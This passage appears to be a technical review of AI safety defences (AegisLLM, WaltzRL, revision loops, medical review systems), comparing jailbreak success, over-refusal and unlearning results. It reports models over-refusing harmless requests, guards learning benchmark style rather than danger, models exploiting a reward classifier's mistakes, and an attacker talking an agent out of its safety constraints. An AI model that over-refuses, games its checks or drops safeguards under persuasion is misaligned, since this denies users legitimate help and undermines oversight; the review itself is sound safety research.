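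Full refusals rose by 0.8 percentage points, as expected from a system that can only replace answers with refusals. Full compliance also rose, by 2.7 points, although it would have stayed the same or fallen if the guard and evaluator had only blocked some of the base model's replies. This increase is probably not a benefit of the checking. The responder's DSPy prompt template may have made it answer more directly, or the difference may be noise.

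### Were the prompts fitted to the test?

The researchers tuned the prompts on samples from StrongREJECT and PHTest and then scored the system on the same two sets. They do not say whether they removed the sampled prompts before scoring. Even if they did, an agent could score well by learning how the two sets differ in style, without getting better at recognising harmful requests in general, because every unsafe example came from one set and every safe example from the other. The other methods in the table did not get this tuning, so the comparison favours AegisLLM.

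The best evidence against this objection is the paper's adaptation test. Cai and colleagues selected the 15 StrongREJECT attacks that worked best on the base model. They tuned the system on five examples from each of 5, 10 or all 15 attacks, then tested it on all 15.

| Attacks used for tuning | Refusals across all 15 attacks (%) | False refusals on PHTest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.7 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 67.0 | 9.0 |
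| 15 | 73.0 | 10.3 |

The paper takes these results as a sign that the system generalises from a few examples. The system does refuse many attacks that were not in the tuning data. Even if it had refused every example of the five known attacks, it would have needed to refuse 41% of the examples of the ten new ones to reach 60.7% overall.

But the paper doesn't report known and new attacks separately, and a rough calculation suggests that tuning on more attacks may not have helped the system refuse new ones. After tuning on all 15 attacks, the system refused 73.0%. If it also refused 73.0% of the known attacks in the two smaller runs, and each attack counts equally, then it refused about 55% of new attacks whether it was tuned on five attacks or ten. On those assumptions, the overall rate rose only because known attacks made up more of the test.

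The paper also reports no refusal rate for these attacks before tuning, so some of the 55% may come from the untuned guard or the base model's own refusals. Because the harmful prompts still come from StrongREJECT and the harmless ones from PHTest, the test cannot rule out that the agents learned the style of the two sets. A convincing test would need harmful and harmless prompts from sources not used in the tuning.

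The test also doesn't quite support the paper's claim of real-time adaptation, because someone has to notice a new attack, label examples of it and run the search again. Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, criticise AegisLLM for treating each interaction independently. Their own system has a lasting memory, and their evaluation of it avoids most of the tuning problem. The memory starts empty and, at each prompt, contains only rules learned from earlier failures. One model decides when to learn, and a different one scores the results. They did not run AegisLLM under the same conditions.

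### Hiding what the model knows

AegisLLM's most striking results come from WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The aim is to make the model do badly on these questions while still doing well elsewhere. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

Llama-3-8B alone answered 70.8% of the biology questions correctly, 51.0% of the chemistry questions and 47.2% of the cybersecurity questions. With AegisLLM, it answered 25.4%, 27.2% and 24.4% correctly. These scores were lower in every subject than those for any of the methods that retrain the model. The paper calls this near-perfect unlearning.

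However, the deflector answers every flagged question at random, so the score mainly measures how often the guard flags a WMDP question. Before the researchers tuned its prompt, the guard flagged 74.0% of them on average. Afterwards, it flagged 97.9%. The base model's average over the three subjects is 56.3%, and if it keeps that accuracy on the questions that the guard misses, the expected results are:

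```
before tuning:  0.740 × 25% + 0.260 × 56.3% = 33.1%   (reported: 33.2%)
after tuning:   0.979 × 25% + 0.021 × 56.3% = 25.7%   (reported: 26.0%)
```

The calculation reproduces the reported accuracy almost exactly without assuming that the model has forgotten anything. AegisLLM does not change the model's weights, so a hazardous question that gets past the guard reaches a model with all of its knowledge. WMDP's designers wanted to remove the knowledge so that a model would be safer even after a successful jailbreak. AegisLLM does not provide that protection, and it does not help if someone copies the model and runs it without the agents. For a company that keeps its model on its own servers, hiding the knowledge may be enough, provided that the guard also catches disguised questions, which the WMDP tests did not include.

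The guard also flags some harmless questions. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, accuracy fell from 63.1% for the base model to 58.4%. Random answers to the 8.3% of questions that the tuned guard flagged would account for about 3.2 points of the 4.7-point drop. In practice, a random answer would be worse than a refusal, because the user could not tell it was a guess.

Tuning helped all four of the backbones that the researchers tried.

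| Backbone | WMDP questions flagged, before and after tuning (%) | MMLU questions flagged, before and after tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0, 97.9 | 5.4, 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 8B | 85.5, 93.5 | 12.7, 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.7, 95.2 | 2.9, 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 68.1, 89.6 | 3.7, 4.9 |

With the DeepSeek and Qwen models, the tuned guard flagged more of WMDP and less of MMLU, so it got better at distinguishing the two sets rather than just stricter. With the other two models it flagged more of both, but the increase on WMDP was at least eight times the increase on MMLU. Memorised questions can't explain these gains, because the tuning sample contained only 50 WMDP questions, about 1.4% of the set.

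A guard can get better at guessing which set a question comes from without getting better at judging danger, though. Before tuning, GPT-4o flagged 68.1% of WMDP questions, the lowest share of any model tested, yet it is unlikely to be worse at recognising hazards than an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Many WMDP questions don't look hazardous. In the paper's samples, an untuned guard allowed a question about what number a short program returns, while a tuned one flagged it on the grounds that understanding functions helps people find vulnerabilities. Tuned guards also flagged questions about measuring an acid's concentration at home and about which group of organisms is least likely to infect humans. These verdicts are correct under the benchmark's labels, but a chatbot that followed them would be of little use to a science student.

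The labels in the tuned prompts are inconsistent. The prompt for Llama-3-8B includes a textbook question about cloning frogs as an example of hazardous knowledge, with a note that connects it to bioweapons, while the prompt for the DeepSeek model presents the same question as safe.

TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, avoids the tuning problem because the researchers used it without optimising any prompts. The guard receives a list of authors and must catch questions about them. With Llama-3-8B as the backbone, AegisLLM caught 97.1% of these questions, against 59.4% for an earlier filtering method. With Qwen2.5-72B, it caught 99.9%, against 98.7%. But spotting a name on a list is much easier than judging intent. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for questions about authors the model was still allowed to discuss, so a guard that flagged every question would have scored 100%.

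### How much does the evaluator contribute?

The paper's ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system to see what it contributes, compares tuned and untuned prompts. The paper does not test AegisLLM with either the guard or the evaluator removed.

On WMDP, the evaluator can hardly have contributed anything. The responder returns a single letter and the evaluator's prompt contains only that letter, so the evaluator would have to judge from "B" alone whether the response reveals hazardous knowledge. The arithmetic above also shows that the evaluator could account for almost none of the result. The WMDP results are therefore evidence about a well-tuned guard, not about two checks working together.

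For jailbreaks, the evaluator may well matter, since a disguised request can get past the guard and still lead to a recognisably harmful answer. The closest test of an evaluator alone is a version of Self-Examination that puts the question to the checking model first. It scored 0.040 on StrongREJECT, about the same as AegisLLM, but gave full answers to only 64.7% of the PHTest prompts, compared with 88.5% for AegisLLM. AegisLLM's advantage could come from the guard, its more permissive policy or the tuning, and the paper's figures cannot separate these. Running the tuned guard alone and the tuned evaluator alone on the same prompts would settle the question.

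### A lenient guard and a strict evaluator

In the jailbreak tests, the guard and the evaluator followed the same written policy. When two checks in sequence can each block a request, an attack has to get past both, but either check can also stop a harmless request. To reduce false refusals, Cai and colleagues suggest in an appendix that the two agents use different defaults. The guard would treat a request as safe unless it showed clear signs of harm, and the evaluator would treat a draft as unsafe unless it met specific safety criteria. Borderline requests would then get what the paper calls a "second chance".

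The idea makes sense because a draft can often be judged safe or harmful even when the request is ambiguous. A question about poisons could come from a novelist or a murderer, but an answer about symptoms and antidotes is safe to give to either. The invented figures below show how the arrangement could help with 100 harmless and 100 harmful borderline requests, assuming the base model answers all of them.

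| Arrangement | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Strict guard, lenient evaluator | guard stops 20, evaluator stops 4: 24 in total | 20 pass the guard, evaluator stops 10: 10 remain |
| Lenient guard, strict evaluator | guard stops 0, evaluator stops 15: 15 in total | 50 pass the guard, evaluator stops 40: 10 remain |

Both arrangements let 10 harmful answers through, but the one with the lenient guard refuses nine fewer harmless requests. This works only if the strict evaluator is good at recognising safe drafts. If it wrongly rejected 30 of them instead of 15, the arrangement would refuse more harmless requests than the one it replaced. It also uses more compute, because the base model writes many drafts that the system discards.

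The researchers did not test the suggestion, and AegisLLM would need changes to benefit from it. When the evaluator rejects a draft, the request returns to the guard, so a lenient guard would have to accept the evaluator's verdict instead of clearing the request again. The evaluator would also need to see the request, because a strict evaluator that reads only the draft would probably reject many safe answers.

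## Is it better to revise a risky answer than to refuse it?

A system that can only block answers cannot make an overcautious model more helpful. WaltzRL sends unsafe answers and needless refusals back for rewriting, and it trains both the agent that writes and revises answers and the agent that reviews them. Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University released it in October 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They also tested the same two agents without training and a single model trained alone, so their results help separate the effect of training from the effect of a second agent.

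### From draft to revision

When the feedback agent labels a draft unsafe or over-refusing, only its advice enters the conversation, as a new user message. The base model then writes a second answer. Its system prompt requires it to use good suggestions without mentioning them and to address only the original question.

The feedback agent's prompt lists 14 kinds of forbidden content, adapted from the policy of Llama Guard 3. The prompt permits analysis, history and news reporting on any subject, and gives avoiding over-refusal the same importance as safety.

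In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about legitimate ways to disguise the source of income, and the base model refuses. The feedback agent labels this an over-refusal and tells the model it can discuss lawful tax and financial planning, such as blind trusts and offshore accounts. The model's second answer explains both and warns that they must comply with tax law.

### Rewarding advice that works

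WaltzRL uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An answer from the base model scores 1 if it is neither unsafe nor an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. WildGuard, an open safety classifier, labels whether each answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. A refusal counts as an over-refusal only if the prompt came from the harmless part of the training data.

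The feedback agent's reward has three parts:

```
feedback reward = 0.65 × improvement × labels correct
                + 0.25 × labels correct
                + 0.10 × valid format
```

"Improvement" is the base model's reward after the revision minus its reward before, so it can be 1, 0 or −1. It is 0 if there was no revision. "Labels correct" is 1 if both of the agent's labels match the reference labels and 0 otherwise. Training has two stages, and the second leaves out the middle line of the formula. The table shows the feedback agent's reward in each case, assuming its output has a valid format.

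| Draft and labels | Result | Reward in stage 1 | Reward in stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad draft, correct labels | revision is good | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Bad draft, correct labels | revision is still bad | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Bad draft, wrong labels | any | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Good draft, correct labels | no revision | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Good draft, wrongly flagged | revision is still good | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Good draft, wrongly flagged | revision is bad | 0.10 | 0.10 |

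Suppose the base model needlessly refuses a question. If the feedback agent recognises the over-refusal and its advice leads to a proper answer, the agent earns the full reward. If the base model refuses again, the agent gets credit in the first stage for the correct verdict but nothing for the advice. If the agent mistakes the refusal for an unsafe answer, it earns only the 0.10 for format, even if the revised answer is good.

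Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, the improvement reward never penalises advice that makes an answer worse, although they say it does. An answer can get worse only if the draft was good, and a good draft goes back for revision only if the feedback agent wrongly flagged it. That wrong label sets the whole improvement term to zero. A false alarm lowers the agent's reward by 0.25 in the first stage but has no effect in the second, where the agent gets 0.10 on a good draft whether it approves the draft, flags it harmlessly or causes the base model to make it worse. The only remaining restraint is a general penalty on both agents for moving too far from the models they started as.

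In the debates described earlier, an agent told to object could find fault with almost anything. WaltzRL should discourage empty objections to bad drafts, because it gives the larger reward only for advice that works. It does much less to discourage needless objections to good drafts.

### Why training takes two stages

The training set contained 10,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and 10,000 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from OR-Bench. In the first stage, which used half of each, the researchers froze the base model and trained only the feedback agent. The feedback agent needed many bad drafts to learn the labels, and a base model trained at the same time would have produced fewer and fewer of them.

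Both agents learn in the second stage. The researchers removed the separate label reward here because most drafts were becoming satisfactory, and the reviewing agent could have earned it by approving nearly everything. For each prompt, the base model trains on either its first draft or its revision, chosen at random, so that it learns both to write good drafts and to use advice.

The group chose this schedule after training feedback agents with three versions of the reward, each paired with a frozen base model. Removing the separate label reward from the full version made the advice slightly more useful but the labels less accurate. Label accuracy fell further when the researchers also stopped requiring correct labels for the improvement reward. All three versions included the improvement reward, so this comparison does not show how much that reward contributes.

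Without the second stage, attack success on WildJailbreak was 11.7% instead of 4.6%, and over-refusal on OR-Bench was 35.1% instead of 9.9%. Two untrained agents over-refused only 18.3% of the time on OR-Bench, so training the feedback agent alone was worse for harmless prompts than leaving it untrained. The partly trained agent had probably become too selective, since it flagged only 29.9% of the OR-Bench drafts, while the frozen base model refuses about 45% of those prompts.

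### How much comes from training, and how much from the second agent?

The main results are averages over three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless prompts.

| System | Average attack success (%) | Average over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| Two untrained agents | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| One model trained alone | 12.2 | 8.6 |
| Untrained base model with template advice from true labels | 7.0 | 16.6 |
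| WaltzRL | 3.7 | 7.6 |

Revising was clearly better than blocking in this experiment. WaltzRL had the lowest rates of both attack success and over-refusal. Putting Llama Guard 4 behind the singly trained model reduced attack success to 5.3% but raised over-refusal to 14.9%, about twice WaltzRL's rate.

But training one model alone with the same answer reward produced 63% of the total fall in attack success and 94% of the fall in over-refusal. Adding a second agent and training the two together mainly helped against attacks, lowering their success rate from 12.2% to 3.7%. Average over-refusal fell by only one more percentage point, from 8.6% to 7.6%.

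One ablation comes closer to isolating that benefit. Zhang's group trained the base model only on its first drafts, much as they trained the single model, but kept the trained feedback agent. The attack success rate was 3.7%, and the over-refusal rate was 8.6%, the same as the singly trained model's. The feedback agent therefore apparently stopped about 70% of the attacks that still succeeded after training, without increasing over-refusal. Training the base model to use advice accounted for the final one-point drop in over-refusal. Training it only on revisions gave worse results, with an attack success rate of 5.8% and an over-refusal rate of 9.2%.

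The singly trained model did better than the untrained pair on familiar attacks but worse on unfamiliar ones, a difference the averages don't show. On WildJailbreak, which supplied the training attacks, the attack success rate was 13.2% for the singly trained model and 19.4% for the untrained pair. On FORTRESS, a test of national-security and public-safety risks that was not used in training, the rates were 22.8% and 17.0%, and WaltzRL's was 6.2%. A model trained on one collection of attacks may lose some of its advantage on another, while a reviewer with a written policy depends less on the collection.

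There is no such evidence for over-refusal. Nearly all the improvement came on OR-Bench, which also supplied training prompts, though the researchers removed any that appeared in the test. On the harmless FORTRESS prompts, the base model's over-refusal rate was already low at 6.0%, and it fell to 5.4%.

The comparison also lacks an important control, a single model trained to draft, criticise and revise its own answer with the same amount of computing as WaltzRL. This would be a fairer test because WaltzRL gets a second model's written reasoning and, when needed, a second attempt at the answer, while the singly trained model gets one attempt. If the control matched WaltzRL, the improvement would be due to revision and not to having two separately trained agents.

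### A correct verdict without an explanation

The template row in the table tests how much a perfect verdict can help. The researchers turned each draft's reference labels into a stock sentence telling the base model to avoid unsafe content or to avoid over-refusing. The base model received no training.

The stock sentences worked well on unsafe drafts but less well on unnecessary refusals. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 39.0% to 10.6%. Over-refusal on OR-Bench fell only from 45.3% to 28.2%, so most of the refusals remained even though the model had been correctly told that it was refusing too much. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may read an instruction to stop refusing as a request for risky content, and that it needs a reason to believe that answering is safe.

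The evidence for this is a comparison of the template with WaltzRL, but WaltzRL also has a trained base model. The untrained pair is a better comparison because it uses the same untrained base model as the template and differs mainly in the feedback. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model wrote that feedback and often got the verdict wrong, yet over-refusal on OR-Bench fell to 18.3%, ten points lower than with perfect verdicts. Explanations therefore seem to matter for over-refusal, though they may work partly by giving the base model something to copy. After training, the feedback agent sometimes wrote out sentences for the answer without being instructed to.

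Persuasive advice can also make a model less safe. On StrongREJECT, the third set of attacks, the base model alone gave no unsafe answers. With an untrained reviewer, it answered 3.8% of the prompts unsafely, probably because the advice led it to abandon some correct refusals. WaltzRL reduced this rate to 0.3%. The template advice caused no such failures, because the model was never told to reconsider a correct refusal.

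### Why mistaken labels do limited harm

Even after training, the feedback agent is a mediocre classifier. Both of its labels matched the reference on 70.1% of WildJailbreak drafts and 60.6% of OR-Bench drafts. The untrained agent scored slightly higher on OR-Bench, at 63.9%, but on different drafts.

WaltzRL's feedback agent flagged 43.1% of the OR-Bench drafts. A system that refused every flagged request would have had an over-refusal rate at least that high, which would make it unusable. WaltzRL's rate was 9.9%, because the base model could write another acceptable answer after a false positive. Revision therefore makes false positives much less harmful to the user, which is probably the strongest practical argument for it. They still add delay, because the base model has to write an unnecessary second answer.

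The second-stage reward does not penalize the feedback agent for flagging good drafts, which may also help explain the high trigger rate. The agent flagged 29.9% of the OR-Bench drafts before that stage and 43.1% afterwards, even though the base model's first drafts had been improving.

The agent intervened much less often on ordinary requests. AlpacaEval is a general test in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The untrained feedback agent triggered a revision on 42.6% of the test's prompts and lowered the base model's length-adjusted win rate from 37.2% to 32.2%. The trained agent intervened on only 6.7%, and the win rate fell from 35.9% to 35.3%. The lower starting point suggests that training the base model reduced its win rate by a further 1.3 points.

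Other general abilities barely changed. The base model's score went from 34.8% to 33.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and from 68.0% to 68.1% on MMLU, and stayed at 37.0% on TruthfulQA. This is a good result for training that included no ordinary requests. A reviewer needs testing on such requests, because the untrained pair looked useful on the safety tests but made everyday answers noticeably worse.

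### What counts as a repair

WaltzRL's reward does not measure whether an answer is useful or true. In a second example from the paper, a user asks for the advantages of downplaying the importance of environmental conservation. After an initial refusal, the feedback agent recommends neutrality and supplies a sentence about differing perspectives. The base model then writes a balanced overview of conservation and economic growth. Zhang and colleagues present this as a success because the model no longer refuses, but the overview does not explain what anyone would gain by downplaying conservation.

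The third example starts with a request, framed as fiction, for code that cracks passwords with a precomputed table. The base model writes a short Python program that could appear in an introductory course. The feedback agent labels it unsafe, and the revision replaces the code with a history of such attacks and advice on preventing them. This is a sensible answer if the policy forbids help with hacking. However, the history mentions a group of hackers called "forum member", which appears to be invented, and a safety classifier isn't designed to catch harmless falsehoods.

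WildGuard supplied the training rewards and also scored the safety tests. A model trained against a classifier can learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes as well as to follow the rule it is meant to enforce. This gives the model trained alone and WaltzRL an advantage over the untrained systems, and perhaps inflates their scores. It matters less when comparing those two with each other. Human labels on a sample of the final answers, or a different judge, would show how much of the gain is real.

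Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only English prompts and fixed attacks. They argue that an attacker now has to jailbreak both agents, but nobody in these tests rewrote a prompt after it failed. They also allowed only one revision because they had limited computing power, so the results don't cover longer exchanges.

Both agents were 8-billion-parameter models from 2024, and current frontier models over-refuse less. In Jordan's tests, for instance, most of the over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard came from the classifier in front of Claude Opus 5 rather than the model. For such a model, the larger gain might come from replacing some of the classifier's blocks with revisions. WaltzRL did not test this.

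### Can either agent work without the other?

Zhang and colleagues fitted the feedback agent to one particular base model and leave a general-purpose version to future work. The dependence may also run the other way. On WildJailbreak, the feedback agent flagged 48.2% of drafts, and 29.9% of its verdicts were wrong. If both figures cover the same drafts, the flags were correct on at least 18.3% of them:

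```
flagged drafts − wrong verdicts = 48.2% − 29.9% = 18.3%
```

All of those drafts were unsafe, since refusing a harmful prompt never counts as over-refusal. The jointly trained base model therefore wrote unsafe first drafts at least 18.3% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the singly trained model. The feedback agent caught most of them, and the final unsafe rate was 4.6%. Without a working feedback agent, however, the jointly trained base model would probably be less safe than the singly trained one. This may be partly because some of its training went into revisions instead of first drafts.

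*SafeBranch* (2026) tested this kind of dependence in embodied agents, which carry out tasks in physical or simulated surroundings. The researchers trained agents on two versions of the same data, one with a critic's guidance in the prompt and one without it, then tested them all on the same 32 tasks with no critic. Agents trained with the guidance scored 4 to 15 percentage points lower on the main safety measure, depending on the training method. They made more progress on their tasks, but did so unsafely.

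*SafeBranch* uses the critic's advice to find a safer action, then deletes the advice and trains the agent to choose that action from the original situation. WaltzRL could add a similar step by training the base model to produce a good revision as its first draft. This could make the base model safer on its own, and the feedback agent could remain as a second check.

Another option is to leave the base model frozen and train a critic to advise it in the middle of a task, as *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes. The method saves the state of an unfinished task, tries several pieces of advice from that point, and rewards each according to how the task ends. Unlike WaltzRL's feedback agent, the critic does not first have to judge whether the work so far is correct. The study is about task completion, not safety, but its method could be worth trying on refusals,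 since WaltzRL's first stage also left the base model frozen and did poorly on them.

### Successors and alternatives in 2026

None of the 2026 studies discussed here repeats the WaltzRL experiment. The closest successor is *A²Safe* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a system for answering questions about images. The paper cites WaltzRL and keeps its idea of rewarding improvement, but changes how the system decides when to revise.

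In A²Safe, one agent records the relevant objects in the image, the intention behind the question and any risky relation between the two. A second drafts an answer, and a third can criticise it. A separate router decides whether to release the draft, order one review or allow several, based on the estimated risk, the system's confidence in its evidence, the uncertainty of the answer and any disagreement between the first two agents. The critic can recommend a direct answer, a limited answer or a refusal. In WaltzRL, the feedback agent reads every draft and decides for itself whether to intervene.

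A²Safe also trains on altered copies of its examples. Some copies change an irrelevant detail, such as the background, and should get the same verdict, while others change the detail that creates the danger and should get a different one. WaltzRL does not do this, and its agents could do well by recognising the style of WildJailbreak and OR-Bench prompts, as AegisLLM's tuned guard might have done with its own two sets.

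Xu and colleagues report a safety score of 95.72 on SIUO, a test in which a harmless image and a harmless question can be dangerous together. Their system refused 14.67% of the harmless requests in MOSSBench and used 27.8% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. These results can't be compared with WaltzRL's because the models and tests are different, but they suggest that selective revision can extend beyond text with a moderate increase in token use.

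Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, try to get a similar benefit from one model. They argue that safety-trained models often use their reasoning as a "rubber stamp" for a decision they have already made. On 1,000 harmful prompts, four open reasoning models rarely explored a harmful line of thought, and when they did, the final answer tended to be harmful too.

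Kim and Kumar's model, SEAR, earns one reward for exploring in its reasoning how it might fulfil a harmful request, and another for then answering safely. The risky reasoning works a little like WaltzRL's unsafe draft, since the model can examine a dangerous interpretation before it decides what to say. When they applied the combined reward to the whole output, the reasoning grew steadily more harmful and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. They stabilised training by capping the reward for harmful reasoning and then rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately.

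SEAR, with only 1.5 billion parameters, had the best balance of safety and over-refusal among the tested open models of its class and size. This weakens the case that resolving an ambiguous request requires a second agent, though comparing SEAR with WaltzRL on the same base model would be a much stronger test. A developer would presumably have to hide SEAR's reasoning from users, since it contains the harmful material.

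*TriPlay-RL* (2026) addresses WaltzRL's fixed attacks and fixed judge. It trains three roles in a loop: an attacker that disguises harmful requests, a defender that responds, and an evaluator that judges the responses. The argument for training the evaluator is that a fixed one cannot keep up as the other two improve. Training the attacker could expose weaknesses that a static set of prompts misses. But an evaluator that changes during training is harder to trust as a measure of progress, so the final test would still need an outside judge.

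## Does repeating the critique and revision keep making an answer safer?

WaltzRL stops after one revision. Other systems let the base model keep revising until a checker approves the answer or the system reaches a limit, usually two to five rounds. Extra rounds can help. *SafeAgent* (2025), a system for agents that take actions, reports safety above 80% after five rounds of reflection. But in the studies of written answers below, most answers that passed needed at most two revisions. The checker that triggered the revisions usually also determined whether they had worked.

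### What a loop needs

A revision improves an answer only if the evaluator detects the fault, the feedback identifies it and the base model can correct it. Suppose a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a fever medicine for a child. An evaluator without the correct dosing information will approve the answer. If the evaluator has that information but returns only "unsafe", the base model may delete a useful warning and keep the wrong number. If the feedback identifies the dose as wrong but doesn't give the right one, a base model without the dosing information can only guess again or leave the dose out.

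Evaluators may notice more problems when they have less to check. *Prompt Engineering an Informational Chatbot for Education on Mental Health* describes a chatbot whose developers found by trial and error that model judges agreed much better with people on narrower tasks, and divided the checking among three judges.

Feedback can also make an answer worse. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) points out that weaker models write poor critiques or fail to use good ones. It also warns that an attacker may get an agent to remove its own safety constraints by complaining that a plan is too cautious.

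Most systems stop the loop as soon as the evaluator approves a draft, so each extra round gives the evaluator another chance to approve an unsafe answer by mistake. The invented figures below start with 1,000 unsafe first drafts. The evaluator catches 90% of unsafe drafts and never rejects a safe one. Each revision repairs half of the drafts it receives, and the system refuses to answer if the evaluator rejects the last draft.

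| Revisions allowed | Safe answers released | Unsafe answers released | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 900 |
| One | 450 | 145 | 405 |
| Four | 785 | 178 | 37 |

More rounds turn most of the refusals into safe answers, but they also release more unsafe ones. This result assumes that the evaluator's mistakes are independent from round to round. If it always missed the same faults and always caught the others, the number of unsafe answers would stay at 100. Real evaluators probably fall between these two cases. In the DialogGuard experiments, Luo and Laban found that a single judge's scores were sensitive to random variation in the model's output, and that combining several judgements made the scores more consistent.

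### Stalls, setbacks and empty caution

The RAIL Guard experiment described earlier also shows several ways a loop can fail. Verma and colleagues set the pass mark at 7 out of 10, and the original model reached it more often with feedback than with blind retries.

Even with feedback, the original model failed to repair 169 of the 426 outputs. Verma's group attribute 112 of these failures to low scores on transparency, accountability and inclusivity, on which more than 80% of all outputs failed. Meeting these criteria includes citing sources and leaving a record that an auditor could check. A model often can't do this by rewriting its text, so repeating the loop stops improving the answer. Another 19 outputs stayed just below the pass mark, and 21, about 5% of the 426, got worse.

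When the researchers counted only the other five qualities, feedback succeeded with 86.6% of outputs and blind retries with 79.8%. So most of these failures disappeared when the model simply tried again. Some may have been due to chance, since an output just below the mark can pass if the model happens to write a slightly better version or the evaluator scores it more generously. The average final score was almost the same, at 6.71 with feedback and 6.72 with blind retries, even though feedback got more outputs past the mark.

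A loop can also alternate between faults. One evaluator might flag a specific dose, and after the base model removes it, another might flag the answer for lacking instructions the patient can follow. The base model then puts the dose back. Verma and colleagues found that revisions raised scores for safety and privacy but lowered them for accountability, though they did not report a full cycle like this one.

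The separate safety-tuned model that rewrote outputs produced the highest final scores, averaging 7.24, but a separate judge found that it made the answers less useful. This happened even though helpfulness is part of one of the eight qualities in RAIL Guard's own score. A loop can therefore drift towards cautious answers with little content, even when its evaluator is supposed to score helpfulness.

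More rounds don't necessarily solve these problems. *BioAgents*, a system for bioinformatics questions, repeated its analysis whenever it rated its own answer below a threshold. Answers that took more rounds ended with lower ratings. Harder questions probably needed more rounds, so the extra rounds may not have caused the lower ratings, but they didn't make up for the difficulty either.

### Five rounds of medical review

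In *Improving the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical AI via Multi-Agent Evaluation Loops*, Ghafoor, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested a loop of up to five rounds on 900 adversarial medical prompts, 100 for each of nine principles of medical ethics from the American Medical Association. They ran the loop once with DeepSeek R1, a general reasoning model, and once with Med-PaLM, Google's medical model.

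Two other models evaluated each answer. LLaMA 3.1 checked it against the ethical principles and scored it from 0 (no violations) to 9. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, assigned a risk level from 1 (general information) to 5 (life-threatening emergency). An answer passed only if both scores were at most 2. Otherwise, the system combined the objections into a short revision plan.

| Result | DeepSeek R1 | Med-PaLM |
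|---|---|---|
| First drafts accepted | 28% | 23% |
| Answers accepted within five rounds | 94.2% | 91.8% |
| Average rounds to acceptance | 2.34 | 2.67 |
| Fall in ethics violation score | 89.1% | 85.4% |
| Risky answers brought down to level 1 or 2 | 92.1% | 90.6% |
| Final answers still at risk level 3 | 5% | 6% |

Few violations remained by this measure. On emergency prompts, the average ethics score fell from 4.8 to 0.6 for DeepSeek R1 and from 5.1 to 0.8 for Med-PaLM. The average ended at 0.5 or lower in the other categories, and no final answer stayed at risk level 4 or 5.

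Most of the improvement came in the early rounds. The first round is an evaluation of the original draft, so an average of 2.34 rounds means fewer than 1.5 revisions per answer. By the third round, 94% of DeepSeek R1's answers and 89% of Med-PaLM's had passed, according to the paper's count of answers accepted in each round.

However, these counts can't be entirely right. They add up to all 900 prompts for each model, even though the paper says that 52 and 74 prompts never passed. They also imply averages of 2.10 and 2.30 rounds, not 2.34 and 2.67. The averages for the nine principles imply a third pair, 2.42 and 2.58. DeepSeek R1 needs fewer rounds than Med-PaLM in all three versions, by 0.16 to 0.33. The abstract also says that Med-PaLM handled privacy better, although it needed 2.9 rounds on those prompts, compared with 2.6 for DeepSeek R1. Med-PaLM needed fewer rounds only on education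 and public health, by 0.1 each.

A more serious weakness is that the same two models, LLaMA 3.1 and Phi-4, guided the revisions and graded the final answers. No clinician checked the results, and the study did not measure whether the answers were useful. Its rules also favor cautious answers that don't help. A flat refusal should pass easily, but any recommendation that requires a clinician's advice counts as level 3, which is too risky to pass. Level 5 covers any answer that addresses a life-threatening emergency, so, read literally, the scale would block advice to call an ambulance for chest pain.

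Ghafoor and colleagues say that for the prompts that never passed, it was generally hard to rewrite the answer safely without making it vague or turning it into a refusal. Refusal is often the right response to an adversarial prompt. The study did not compare the loop with a simple instruction to refuse, which might have achieved similar scores without any revisions.

### What CareGuardAI adds before the first draft

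*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical system that tries to prevent bad drafts as well as repair them. A controller running on the small model Phi-3.5 places each question in one of six risk categories and looks for signs that the patient is vulnerable, such as pregnancy or old age. It can ask multiple-choice questions about missing details before it gives the base model, GPT-4o-mini, instructions such as not to prescribe medication.

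Two evaluators running on Llama-3.1-8B score the draft from 1 to 5. One scores clinical risk. The other rates the draft for false or unsupported claims and for faulty reasoning, and the higher of these two ratings becomes the hallucination score. The system releases the answer only if the clinical and hallucination scores are both at most 2, and otherwise allows up to three rounds of revision.

Scoring clinical risk and hallucination separately helps because a harmless answer can still be false. In one example, an answer attributed migraines to a made-up problem in a "cortisol pathway". It scored 2 for clinical risk and 3 for hallucination, so a safety check alone would have released it. The revised answer named factors such as genetics, stress and lack of sleep.

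| Test set | Prompts | GPT-4o-mini answers meeting both limits | CareGuardAI answers meeting both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatientSafeBench | 466 | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| MedSafetyBench | 450 | 86.7% | 99.8% |
| MedHallu | 200 | 60% | 99.5% |

The revision loop can't explain much of this improvement because the system revised only about seven of 1,116 answers, based on the reported rates. Most of the improvement probably came from the controller. On PatientSafeBench, its instructions alone reduced the share of answers with unsafe advice from 19.7% to 2.8%. For prescription requests, the share fell from 57.7% to 11.3%.

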